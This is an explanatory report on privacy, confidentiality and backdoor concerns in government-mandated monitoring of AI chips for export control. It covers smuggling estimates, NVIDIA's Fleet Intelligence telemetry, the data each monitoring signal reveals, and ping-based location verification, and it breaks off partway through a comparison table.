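# Privacy, Confidentiality and Backdoor Concerns in Government-Mandated Monitoring of Computer Hardware

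## What governments want to learn from chips, and who has reason to object

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run large AI models in data centres. American companies, above all NVIDIA, design most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these advanced chips to China to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) reports that the US government tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025, then loosened them in January 2026, when officials began to judge licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

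Export control has traditionally focused on the sale. Officials and lawmakers now also want proof, months or years later, of where a chip is and what its owner does with it. A monitoring mandate is a law, licence condition or supplier's contract term that requires a chip or its owner to report such facts. NVIDIA announced one on 30 November 2026. It will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Congress is considering another in the proposed Chip Security Act.

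### How a chip drops out of sight

Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export rules forbid. It is easy because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and every sale gives smugglers an opening, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Most of the chips also never enter the United States, because the factories are abroad. NVIDIA's own accounts recorded revenue by where customers were billed. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that customers billed in Singapore brought in 18 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2025, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. Central invoicing is ordinary, but investigators cannot use billing locations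 to determine where the hardware is.

In a common smuggling scheme, a shell company legally imports chips into Malaysia or another third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company vanishes. The researcher Erich Grunewald describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips in Chinese procurement records, which universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

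The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for catching all this. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there. In June 2025 BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad for these visits and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would add 40 such posts and nearly double its funding, to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*.

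Inspection visits can also fail. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 press investigation, which reported that smugglers who were warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines. Former Commerce officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) that the department failed to act on evidence it had, a problem that better data from chips would not solve.

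The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it is to establish even how many chips a company has. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that NVIDIA found about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. NVIDIA then visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. NVIDIA had told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

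### How many chips

In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and the dispute is now about its scale.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Because newer chips do more work than older ones, Epoch AI also converts the total into the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips. The median is 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

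Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. The first adds up the exports alleged in indictments and press investigations, close to 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the total up for undetected schemes. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells. The two estimates, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, overlap considerably. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything between 10 and 80 percent.

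An earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), gave a median estimate of around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is close to that, but Epoch AI took part of its market model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. The chips that NVIDIA initially failed to find at Megaspeed also make up about two-fifths of the alleged total on the export side, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but there is little evidence to support a policy that depends on a more exact number.

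### Four things a mandate can ask for

Lawmakers most often ask for a chip's location. Location verification means any method of checking where a chip is after it is sold. In the ping-based version, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The result can be as coarse as "within reach of Kuala Lumpur".

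A location is of little use unless the inspector knows which chip replied. Governments therefore also want to verify each chip's identity, and a label is not enough because serial numbers have been copied.

Workload covers what the chip computes and for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that a GPU in Singapore would report the same location whether it ran regional services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection has gained force as Chinese firms have rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres, mostly legally. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that extends controls to certain remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The same rule restricts chip sales to third-party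 data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A regulator that cares about remote users will eventually ask about workloads, which contain the owner's secrets.

A government may also want the power to restrict a chip, which would give it control over the machine without necessarily giving it any information. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* similarly distinguishes tools that monitor an exported product from tools that restrict access to it. One such restriction is geofencing, which makes a chip slow down or stop outside its permitted area. AI Frontiers suggests that geofencing could help an understaffed BIS, and adds that making it secure may require more extensive changes to the chips.

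### One chip: monitoring, backdoor, kill switch

If an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU in a Malaysian data centre is enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the server, called the agent, reads the chip's telemetry (operating data such as power draw, temperature and utilisation) and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA says that the agent is read-only and that its source code is public.

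The tool also checks that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself and that the manufacturer can usually update. The check combines a few ideas that come back throughout the subject:

- A device key is a secret number stored in the chip.
- A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public number, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
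- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or program. Changing the original changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly calculate the original from it, though someone with a list of likely originals can hash each one and compare.
- Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running.

In NVIDIA's version, the chip supplies signed measurements of its current state. A remote service compares them with the manufacturer's expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024.

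So far this is monitoring. Facts leave the data centre, and the chip would run just as well if the reports stopped.

A backdoor is a way into a device that bypasses its normal protections and is not under the owner's control. The agent as NVIDIA describes it does not fit this definition, but it runs on the owner's server and maintains an outside connection, and a later version could accept commands as well as send readings. Owners can read the new code, but they cannot refuse it if their contract requires the latest version. Firmware carries a greater risk because few owners can examine it, and a chip that accepts every update with the manufacturer's signature will also accept a harmful one that the manufacturer signed under orders or lost control of.

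A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable or slow a chip remotely. Adding one would take one more firmware rule, which would let the chip run at full speed only if its last pass is less than seven days old. The message would stay the same, but the machine's operation would depend on it, so a broken network link could do the same damage as a deliberate order.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* judges monitoring by whether the user stays in control. It accepts monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA's own tool now meets that standard less well than it did in December 2025, when the company presented it as an opt-in service that customers install for their own benefit. Under the new requirement, a neocloud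 outside the United States will still know about the software but must consent to it as a condition of doing business. Transformer is right that checking a location requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but whether a given product contains one depends on what else its firmware can do and who is allowed to change it.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. An operator might use one to show that a committed record of its computing contains no training run above an agreed size, without handing over the record. A covert channel is a hidden way of sending information inside messages that appear to carry only what the parties agreed. For example, a weekly "pass" message could leak a customer's secret over many weeks by arriving a few thousandths of a second early or late, even though every message would look correct.

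### What each party wants to protect

The host is the party whose hardware is monitored, and the inspector is the party that must be convinced by the result. Under today's export rules, the inspector is BIS. It needs answers that a smuggler cannot forge, and few enough false alarms for a small staff to follow up. It has limited use for detailed telemetry, because it must protect every additional record about a foreign company and may have to defend it in court.

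Chipmakers want to keep their foreign customers and to keep their designs and firmware signing keys secret. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements in the American bill "burdensome". NVIDIA has since moved towards monitoring under political pressure, though Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company can stop smuggling on its own.

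For a cloud operator, the telemetry is a business secret. Utilisation figures show how well the company is selling its capacity, and the inventory shows when it expands. Fleet Intelligence sends these readings to the operator's supplier, Nvidia, which also runs a cloud with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Cloud providers that refuse to join the monitoring programme cannot qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

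The operator's customers have the most to lose from workload monitoring because their models, training data and users' queries pass through the chip. They also have the least say in it, since they are usually not party to the agreement between the operator, chipmaker and regulator.

A buyer state such as Malaysia wants a data-centre industry and dependable access to chips. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested that chips with anti-diversion software or firmware could pass through customs faster. But the buyer state must also consider what would happen if its relations with Washington worsened. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, so a remote shutdown could affect much more than AI companies. Buyers also have some reason to suspect hidden tracking. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export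 Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion. The trackers were in the cargo and not in the chips themselves, but that may not reassure a buyer who learns of them afterwards.

China wants the chips but does not want the United States to have access to or control over them. In 2025, its authorities questioned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors. China's role would change if the two countries ever agreed to limit some uses of AI and verify each other's compliance. Each would then inspect the other's chips and have its own inspected, and neither could be expected to trust equipment that the other had designed alone.

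### The order of work

Anyone designing or judging a monitoring system should first decide what it must establish and the least information needed to establish it, because every later choice depends on that. They should then consider how to check the chip's location, then the identity of the chip that replied, and, only if the rules depend on it, the workload. Once the intended functions are settled, the assessor can test the chip and its firmware for undeclared functions, and then examine whether an outsider, the chipmaker or a government could take over the monitoring channel. Where host and inspector are rivals, both must also be able to trust the measuring equipment. The limits then have to be written into law and contracts, since a software update can undo a purely technical promise. The final step is to judge how buyers and suppliers will react, because a finished design is a better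 basis for that judgement than the word "tracking".

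## Deciding what the monitor may learn

The first design decision is how to word the question the monitor must answer. A broad question such as "Is the buyer using these chips properly?" gives a designer no reason to limit the data the monitor collects. A more specific question is "On the first day of each month, are the 10,000 chips sold under this licence in Malaysia?" Answering it requires no data on the chips' temperature, their workloads or the names of the owner's customers. A regulator worried about remote rental needs a different question, perhaps whether any large customer has its headquarters in China.

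The monitor's question also needs a tolerance for missing responses. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, a few are always broken, unplugged or on their way back to the manufacturer, so a monitor that requires a response from every chip will raise an alarm every month. If the inspector accepts responses from 99 percent, an owner can lose 100 chips without being questioned. Requiring a repair list for the chips that don't respond would mostly prevent this, but it would also show the inspector how often the hardware fails.

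### What each signal gives away

Nearly every signal that could be used to answer such a question also reveals information that nobody asked for. The table covers seven likely signals, on the assumption that the reports reach someone who wants to misuse them.

| Signal | Question it helps answer | What else it reveals | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Is the chip where its licence allows? | The site of an unannounced data centre; transfers between sites | Saboteurs, thieves, military planners |
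| Chip counts | Has part of a shipment gone missing? | Capacity and speed of expansion | Rival clouds; a supplier setting prices |
| Utilisation | How heavily does anyone use the chip? | Unsold capacity; when large jobs start and end | Rival clouds and AI labs; customers bargaining over price |
| Power | Are the utilisation figures plausible? | Approximate amount of computing; cooling problems | Rival AI labs; attackers waiting until a site is under strain |
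| Network traffic | Do the chips work as one cluster? | Size and type of jobs; with addresses, who connects to whom | Intelligence services, rival AI labs |
| Software versions | Is the firmware current and genuine? | Security flaws that the owner has yet to fix | Criminal and state hackers |
| Customer identity | Does a prohibited user rent the chip? | The client list | Rival clouds; governments with an interest in a client |

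Some of these signals reveal much more in combination. Utilisation alone is a business figure, but combined with customers' names it can show which company or ministry has just begun a large project. One signal can also be inferred from another. An owner who withholds utilisation but reports power still discloses most of the utilisation data, because a chip draws far more electricity when computing than when idle. Deleting a field therefore protects the owner only if nobody can reconstruct it from the remaining fields.

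Software versions are more sensitive than they look, though owners have good reason to track them. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a check of each enrolled machine against the company's database of known security flaws. An attacker who obtained the results would know which machines to attack and which flaw to use on each.

### Inferring a training run

Suppose that 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, report 40 percent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so anyone who reads the reports can multiply:

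10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about three times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The owner has disclosed a training run large enough to attract regulators' attention, even though it reported nothing about a model.

A rival could go on to estimate the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. An old rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing is 20 tokens per parameter. On those assumptions, the model has about 500 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. These are weak guesses, since many developers depart from the rule or use only part of a model for each token.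 The cost is easier to estimate. The run took 21.6 million chip-hours, which at an assumed price of $2 an hour comes to about $43 million. Competitors could also see from the end date, without any estimating, that a new model may be coming.

Monitoring tools usually report GPU utilisation as the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, so a chip can score 100 percent while performing a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. Multiplying that figure by the chip's peak speed would greatly overstate how much arithmetic the chip did. A better input is tensor-core activity, the share of time in which the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI are busy.

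Whoever reads the measurements must also work out whether the chips ran one job or thousands of small ones. Chips in a single training run start together, pause together to save progress, and stop together when something fails. Chips that serve the public are busier at some times of day than others. Readings taken every minute make the difference easy to see. A single average for the 90 days hides it but still reveals how much computing the owner did.

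### What a yes or no still reveals

Now suppose that each of the same chips reports once a day, and only on whether it is in the permitted country. The reader can no longer estimate that the chips performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Counting the chips and assuming that they ran at full speed still gives an upper limit of 7.8 × 10²⁵, but there is no lower limit above zero, because the chips may have sat idle for all three months.

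The daily messages also show that a chip is switched on and connected, so a gap suggests an outage or maintenance, and a batch of new chips shows when an expansion took place. The network address on a message may reveal the city and the company. If the message also contains a fixed serial number, whoever reads it can follow that chip from one owner to the next.

Most of this disappears if the owner's own server collects the answers and forwards one message for the whole fleet at a fixed hour. The regulator and the chipmaker already know from the licence and the sale how many chips there should be, so they learn little more from "all present". But a "no" does not identify the missing chips. The rules would need a second step that entitles the inspector, only after a failed answer, to ask for serial numbers and a site visit.

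### Who computes, how often, and who keeps the records

A yes-or-no answer protects the owner only from people who never see the data behind it. If a vendor's server receives a chip's exact position and passes only "yes" to the government, the vendor still knows where the chip is. If the owner's machine does the calculation, neither the vendor nor the government sees the position, but the inspector has to trust a computer that the owner controls. Raw data also help enforcement, because inspectors who learn of a new smuggling trick can search old readings for it. If they have only a "yes" from a check that someone fooled, they have nothing to re-examine.

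How often hardware should report depends on how fast the reported information can change. Moving a rack of servers to another country takes days, so asking for its location every minute produces a detailed record of the owner's operations and hardly any extra protection against diversion. Quarterly checks on known dates would be inadequate, because a smuggler could return the chips in time for each check. Occasional checks on unpredictable dates would catch more diversion than those quarterly checks, while collecting less data than reports every minute.

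Taking readings less often does not protect the owner when each reading is a running total. NVIDIA's monitoring software reads a counter of all the energy a GPU has used since someone last reloaded its driver, the program through which the operating system controls it. A GPU that averages 500 watts for 90 days adds 1,080 kilowatt-hours to the counter, and the monitor's operator can learn that total from one reading on the last day. A designer who relies on infrequent reports to protect the owner has to leave such counters out of them.

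The choice of who keeps the records is harder. Owners reveal the least if they keep their own, but a smuggler would edit them. To make edits detectable, the owner could keep each day's file and send the inspector a hash of it. A file altered afterwards will not match its hash when the inspector asks for it, but this check cannot detect readings that were false from the start. A vendor understands the data best and can spot odd patterns across many customers, but it has a commercial interest in what it reads, and its home government can order it to hand the data over. An independent auditor has no chips or computing to sell, but someone has to pay it, and its collection of many companies' records would be an attractive target. A government can compare the records with customs data and intelligence, which makes them more useful to it but also more alarming to a foreign operator.

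The best arrangement for the Malaysian question at the start is probably that the owner keeps the readings, hashes of them are stored elsewhere, and the regulator receives only a signed monthly answer.

Retention should differ by type of record. Smuggling cases take years (NVIDIA audited Megaspeed in late 2025 over imports that began in 2023), so the signed answers need to be kept at least that long. Detailed telemetry is mainly useful for diagnosing faults, so keeping it for a few weeks is usually enough. Deleting it after that prevents courts from demanding it or thieves from stealing it.

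### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence to help data centres keep their GPUs running, and it collects far more than a location check needs. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for collecting each item. The agent on each server records the serial numbers of GPUs and disks, public and private network addresses, the machine's name, and the versions of its operating system, driver and firmware. It also collects telemetry on memory use and the traffic between GPUs.

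No field on the list holds a customer's name, but operators often name machines after a customer or project. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude models, training data and users' queries.

A lot about the workload can still be inferred from the readings. The agent reports tensor-core activity, which is a better input for the training-run calculation than ordinary utilisation. It also breaks that activity down by number format. NVIDIA describes the integer counter as important for tuning "quantized inference", which means running a finished model with less precise numbers to save time and memory. Heavy use of half-precision arithmetic fits either training or inference, double precision suggests scientific computing, and a busy video encoder suggests streaming. One of NVIDIA's reasons for recording energy is to find out "which workloads or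 tenants consume the most power over time".

By default, the agent sends telemetry every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every day, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. With these settings, each server in the example would send about 129,600 sets of telemetry readings during the 90-day run, and NVIDIA would hold the complete record for about nine months afterward.

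People outside the operator's staff can also use the data. NVIDIA plans to gather "anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults from all its customers to predict failures, but does not explain in its announcement how it makes the signals anonymous. Cloud providers can set alerts on machines that their tenants use and see analyses of some faults on them. NVIDIA says that since version 1.6 customers can also retrieve all of the service's data through a programming interface. Anyone who stole an access key with wide enough permissions could do the same.

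### What owners can inspect and switch off

Before enrolling any machine, an owner can read the agent's public code, which NVIDIA (2026) released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The owner can also run the agent offline, so that it writes its readings to local files instead of sending them, and inspect those files. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide gives the commands for running the agent offline and for unenrolling, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops its reports.

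Owners can also make the agent send less. Separate settings turn off metrics, events, health checks, inventory and attestation, and the reporting interval can be as long as 24 hours. One of NVIDIA's examples excludes the profiling component, whose counters include tensor-core activity. An operator could keep inventory and attestation on and turn off the rest. The agent would still send network addresses and software versions, but not the readings needed for the training-run calculation.

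These checks don't cover what happens to the data inside NVIDIA's service. Reading the agent's code shows what data leaves the server, but not what NVIDIA calculates from it, who in the company can see it, or whether NVIDIA combines it with sales records.

Location is a good example. In a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle in December 2025 as *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The list of collected data includes no such delay, but a server can time the messages it receives without any help from the agent. NVIDIA did add measurements of network delay to the service in version 1.5, which it says are for performance monitoring and troubleshooting. An owner could read every line of the agent's code and still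 not know whether NVIDIA also used those measurements to estimate the machines' location.

The dashboard can group machines by "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, but this does not prove where they are, because the operator can type in the zone when enrolling a machine. Version 1.5 also introduced inventory reports with NVIDIA's digital signature, which come closer to what an auditor needs. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA's service and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the operator's zone labels are true. According to NVIDIA's guide, users can also restrict a report to certain zones, groups or tags, so an auditor should check those filters and compare the number of GPUs in the report with the number sold.

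### From an option to a requirement

When NVIDIA announced the optional version in December 2025, it promised that customers would manage the telemetry, and said in the same post that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a smuggler would not opt in.

The requirement of 30 November 2026 gave Fleet Intelligence a second purpose. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

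The figure of 100,000 is difficult to interpret. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no total for the GPUs in use, so nobody can calculate what share the tool covers. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than 100,000. Coverage also means less for the older generations without attestation, because their reported identity rests on serial numbers and other identifiers that the chip does not sign.

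NVIDIA's announcement left out several things that a neocloud would want to know before enrolling. According to Voltgrid News, it did not give the start date, the GPU generations covered or the consequences of refusing, and it did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. The phrase "for BIS audits" could mean that the operator downloads a signed inventory and hands it over, that NVIDIA supplies the records itself, or that officials get an account on the service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, writes that the records "feed" the audits, which fits all three. The operator knows exactly what the government has seen in the first case, but may not in the other two.

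In the same announcement, NVIDIA created a national security team that reports to the chief executive and will deal with the intelligence community. According to Voltgrid News, the team will assess the security risk of customers as well as products. Telemetry from those customers would help with that work, and NVIDIA's description of the Fleet Intelligence requirement does not limit who inside the company may read the data.

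NVIDIA also did not say on 30 November whether neoclouds may keep the optional readings switched off. If they may, an operator could comply by sending little more than an inventory and a daily attestation. If NVIDIA insists on the default settings, it will receive a minute-by-minute record of how intensively its customers use their GPUs, most of which is irrelevant to where the GPUs are.

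## Checking where a chip is without learning more

Ping-based location verification needs only two short messages, a challenge from a landmark server and a signed reply from the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made the case for using the method on AI chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a rudimentary version already exists for NVIDIA's H100.

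### From a round trip to a distance

The exchange has four steps:

1. The landmark server picks a random number that nobody could have predicted, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

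Each challenge has to be new, because otherwise someone could record an old reply and play it back from somewhere else. Only the landmark's clock matters, so the inspector doesn't have to trust a clock in the owner's building. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so a later technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has the server's ordinary processor carry the messages while the AI chip does the signing.

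The formula for the distance is:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, v is the speed of the signal, T is the measured round-trip time and p is the time the chip spent preparing its reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. Suppose that a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, and that the inspector ignores the processing time:

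At fibre speed: 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km

At the speed of light: 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km

The smaller circle covers most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, and the larger one reaches southern Thailand and the tip of Vietnam. Southern China is outside both circles, roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply, even over a straight connection at the speed of light. Either result therefore rules out China without revealing the chip's address or even which country it is in.

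The 900 km limit is safer because it holds whatever carried the signal, while the 600 km limit assumes ordinary fibre. If the chip needs 1 millisecond to sign, subtracting that time lowers the fibre limit to 500 km. But an inspector who subtracts 4 milliseconds when the chip needed only 1 will calculate a limit of 200 km, and the chip may be well outside it. Subtracting nothing can only make the limit too large, which does no harm when the nearest forbidden territory is 2,000 km away.

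### Why a slow reply proves little

Physics sets a minimum time for a reply but no maximum. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 4,000 km away at fibre speed, a range that includes much of China, or from one in the next street whose messages were delayed by other traffic. Delay can therefore show that a chip is near, but never that it is far away. In countries with less developed networks, internet providers may send domestic traffic through foreign exchange points, so an honest owner's chips could look distant for as long as the provider keeps that route.

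To reduce such errors, the technical proposal has each landmark send a series of pings, typically 20, and keep the fastest result. Congestion and detours can only add time, so the fastest reply gives the most accurate estimate of distance. The proposal also recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Even then, the test has only failed to confirm that the chip is nearby. If officials treat that as proof of smuggling, they will eventually accuse an honest owner who has a bad internet connection.

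The same asymmetry can protect the owner's privacy. A data centre 20 km from the landmark might reply in half a millisecond, which would place it within 50 km. If the rule only requires a reply in under 13 milliseconds, the owner could hold every reply until 6 milliseconds have passed, and its timing would show only that the chips are within 600 km. This doesn't help a smuggler, because adding delay cannot make a distant chip look close. The rules would have to explicitly permit the delay, or the inspector might mistake it for tampering.

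A well-resourced owner may still be able to defeat the check, so a pass is strong evidence of a chip's location but not proof.

### How precise the answer should be

With several landmarks, the inspector can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. More landmarks make this area smaller, which is not always desirable. IAPS thought the ability to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but saw unresolved problems with finding a chip that could be anywhere.

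Confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country also reveals less than finding where it is. IAPS suggests that a regulator able to find chips anywhere could spot large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained on them. With enough landmarks, a location check could therefore become a form of workload monitoring, without any change to the messages.

To narrow down a chip's location further than the speed of light allows, inspectors have to rely on statistics. In the technical proposal, landmarks at known distances ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. A curve that about 95 percent of the observations fall below then gives an estimated maximum distance for any delay. This estimate is weaker than a physical limit because about one in twenty calibration measurements falls outside it. Chips in the same data centre also share a connection,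 so an unusual network route would probably produce thousands of wrong estimates at once.

The proposal cites research that achieved a median error below 100 km. One test in Europe used 80 landmarks, and another in the United States reached similar precision with 450. The precision needed depends on the border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese shore there could rule out the Chinese mainland only if the chip's reply arrived within 0.9 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at the speed of light, or 1.3 milliseconds, assuming they travel at fibre speed. The proposal therefore calls for a dense network of landmarks around Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas.

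An owner's privacy depends on where the landmarks are as well as how many there are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip can measure its location very precisely. For example, a reply within 10 microseconds would place the chip within a kilometre of the landmark if the signal travels at fibre speed.

### What the exchange still exposes

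Supporters of location mandates sometimes overstate how private the method is. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that delay-based checks could confirm a chip's location "without sending any additional data". That is nearly true of the message, which needs only a signed number, but the network carrying it reveals more.

The most obvious leak is the chip's network address, which may reveal more than the ping does. In the technical proposal, the first landmark to make contact passes this address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location, so several operators may learn it.

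Timing patterns can reveal more than a chip's location. IAPS proposes treating a lasting change in round-trip time as a sign that someone has moved the chip, but the same change could show that the owner has switched internet providers. If a chip takes longer to sign when it is busy, frequent pings could give the landmark a rough measure of the chip's workload, which is another reason to check only occasionally.

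Follow-up checks are more intrusive than the ping. Under the technical proposal, the inspector would test a suspicious reading by tracing the route that messages take and asking internet providers and chip users how their networks are laid out. Neither the ping nor these checks would let the inspector read what is on the chip. By contrast, the US government was to hold spare keys for the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s.

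### Relays and independent operators

An owner can hide the addresses of individual machines behind a relay, a server that passes messages between the chips and the landmarks. The landmarks then receive one address instead of thousands. If an independent company runs the relay for several owners, the address may not reveal which owner a chip belongs to, though the relay company will know.

The inspector doesn't have to trust the relay's timing, because an extra stop can only make the signal take longer. If the relay adds 1 millisecond in the Singapore example, the distance limit grows from 600 to 700 km at fibre speed, or from 900 to 1,050 km at the speed of light, which still excludes China. Across the Taiwan Strait, the same delay would use up most of the margin.

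Tech Policy Press objects that people can easily route pings through proxy networks or disable them. A detour adds delay, and a chip that doesn't reply fails the check, which partly answers the objection. Tech Policy Press also warns that tracking could create a "global digital footprint" of sensitive sites. This concern is more serious, and the risk depends largely on who runs the landmarks and who holds the records.

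Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark network. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown's CSET, instead recommends a trusted third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also be better for privacy, because an independent operator could work with only chip numbers and timings, and give the regulator only a list of chips that failed the check.

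However, CSET also wants a single body to know the intended location of every chip, even after the chip changes hands, so that resales don't leave gaps in the reporting. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips and their owners. These records would greatly help investigators, but they would also show where much of the world's AI computing is located, which is far more sensitive than any one ping. One compromise would be to keep the owners' names and sites in a separate database from the ping timings and match the two only when a chip fails a location check.

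NVIDIA's current arrangement has no such separation, because NVIDIA both sold the chips and runs the service that checks their locations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses these locations from telemetry and communication delays.

A more private design would let the chip do the measuring. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a guarantee processor, a secure processor beside an AI chip that checks the chip's use and reports only agreed claims. It could contact a landmark without identifying itself or the chip, time the reply and work out its own position. It would then report to the inspector only that "this device is in an allowable area". Because the inspector would not see the measurement, they would have to trust the processor's clock and calculations.

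### More intrusive ways to check a location

Every common alternative to the ping gives a more exact location and reveals more about the site. The ranges in the table for satellite positioning, network mapping and pings come from IAPS.

| Method | Precision | What else the inspector may learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
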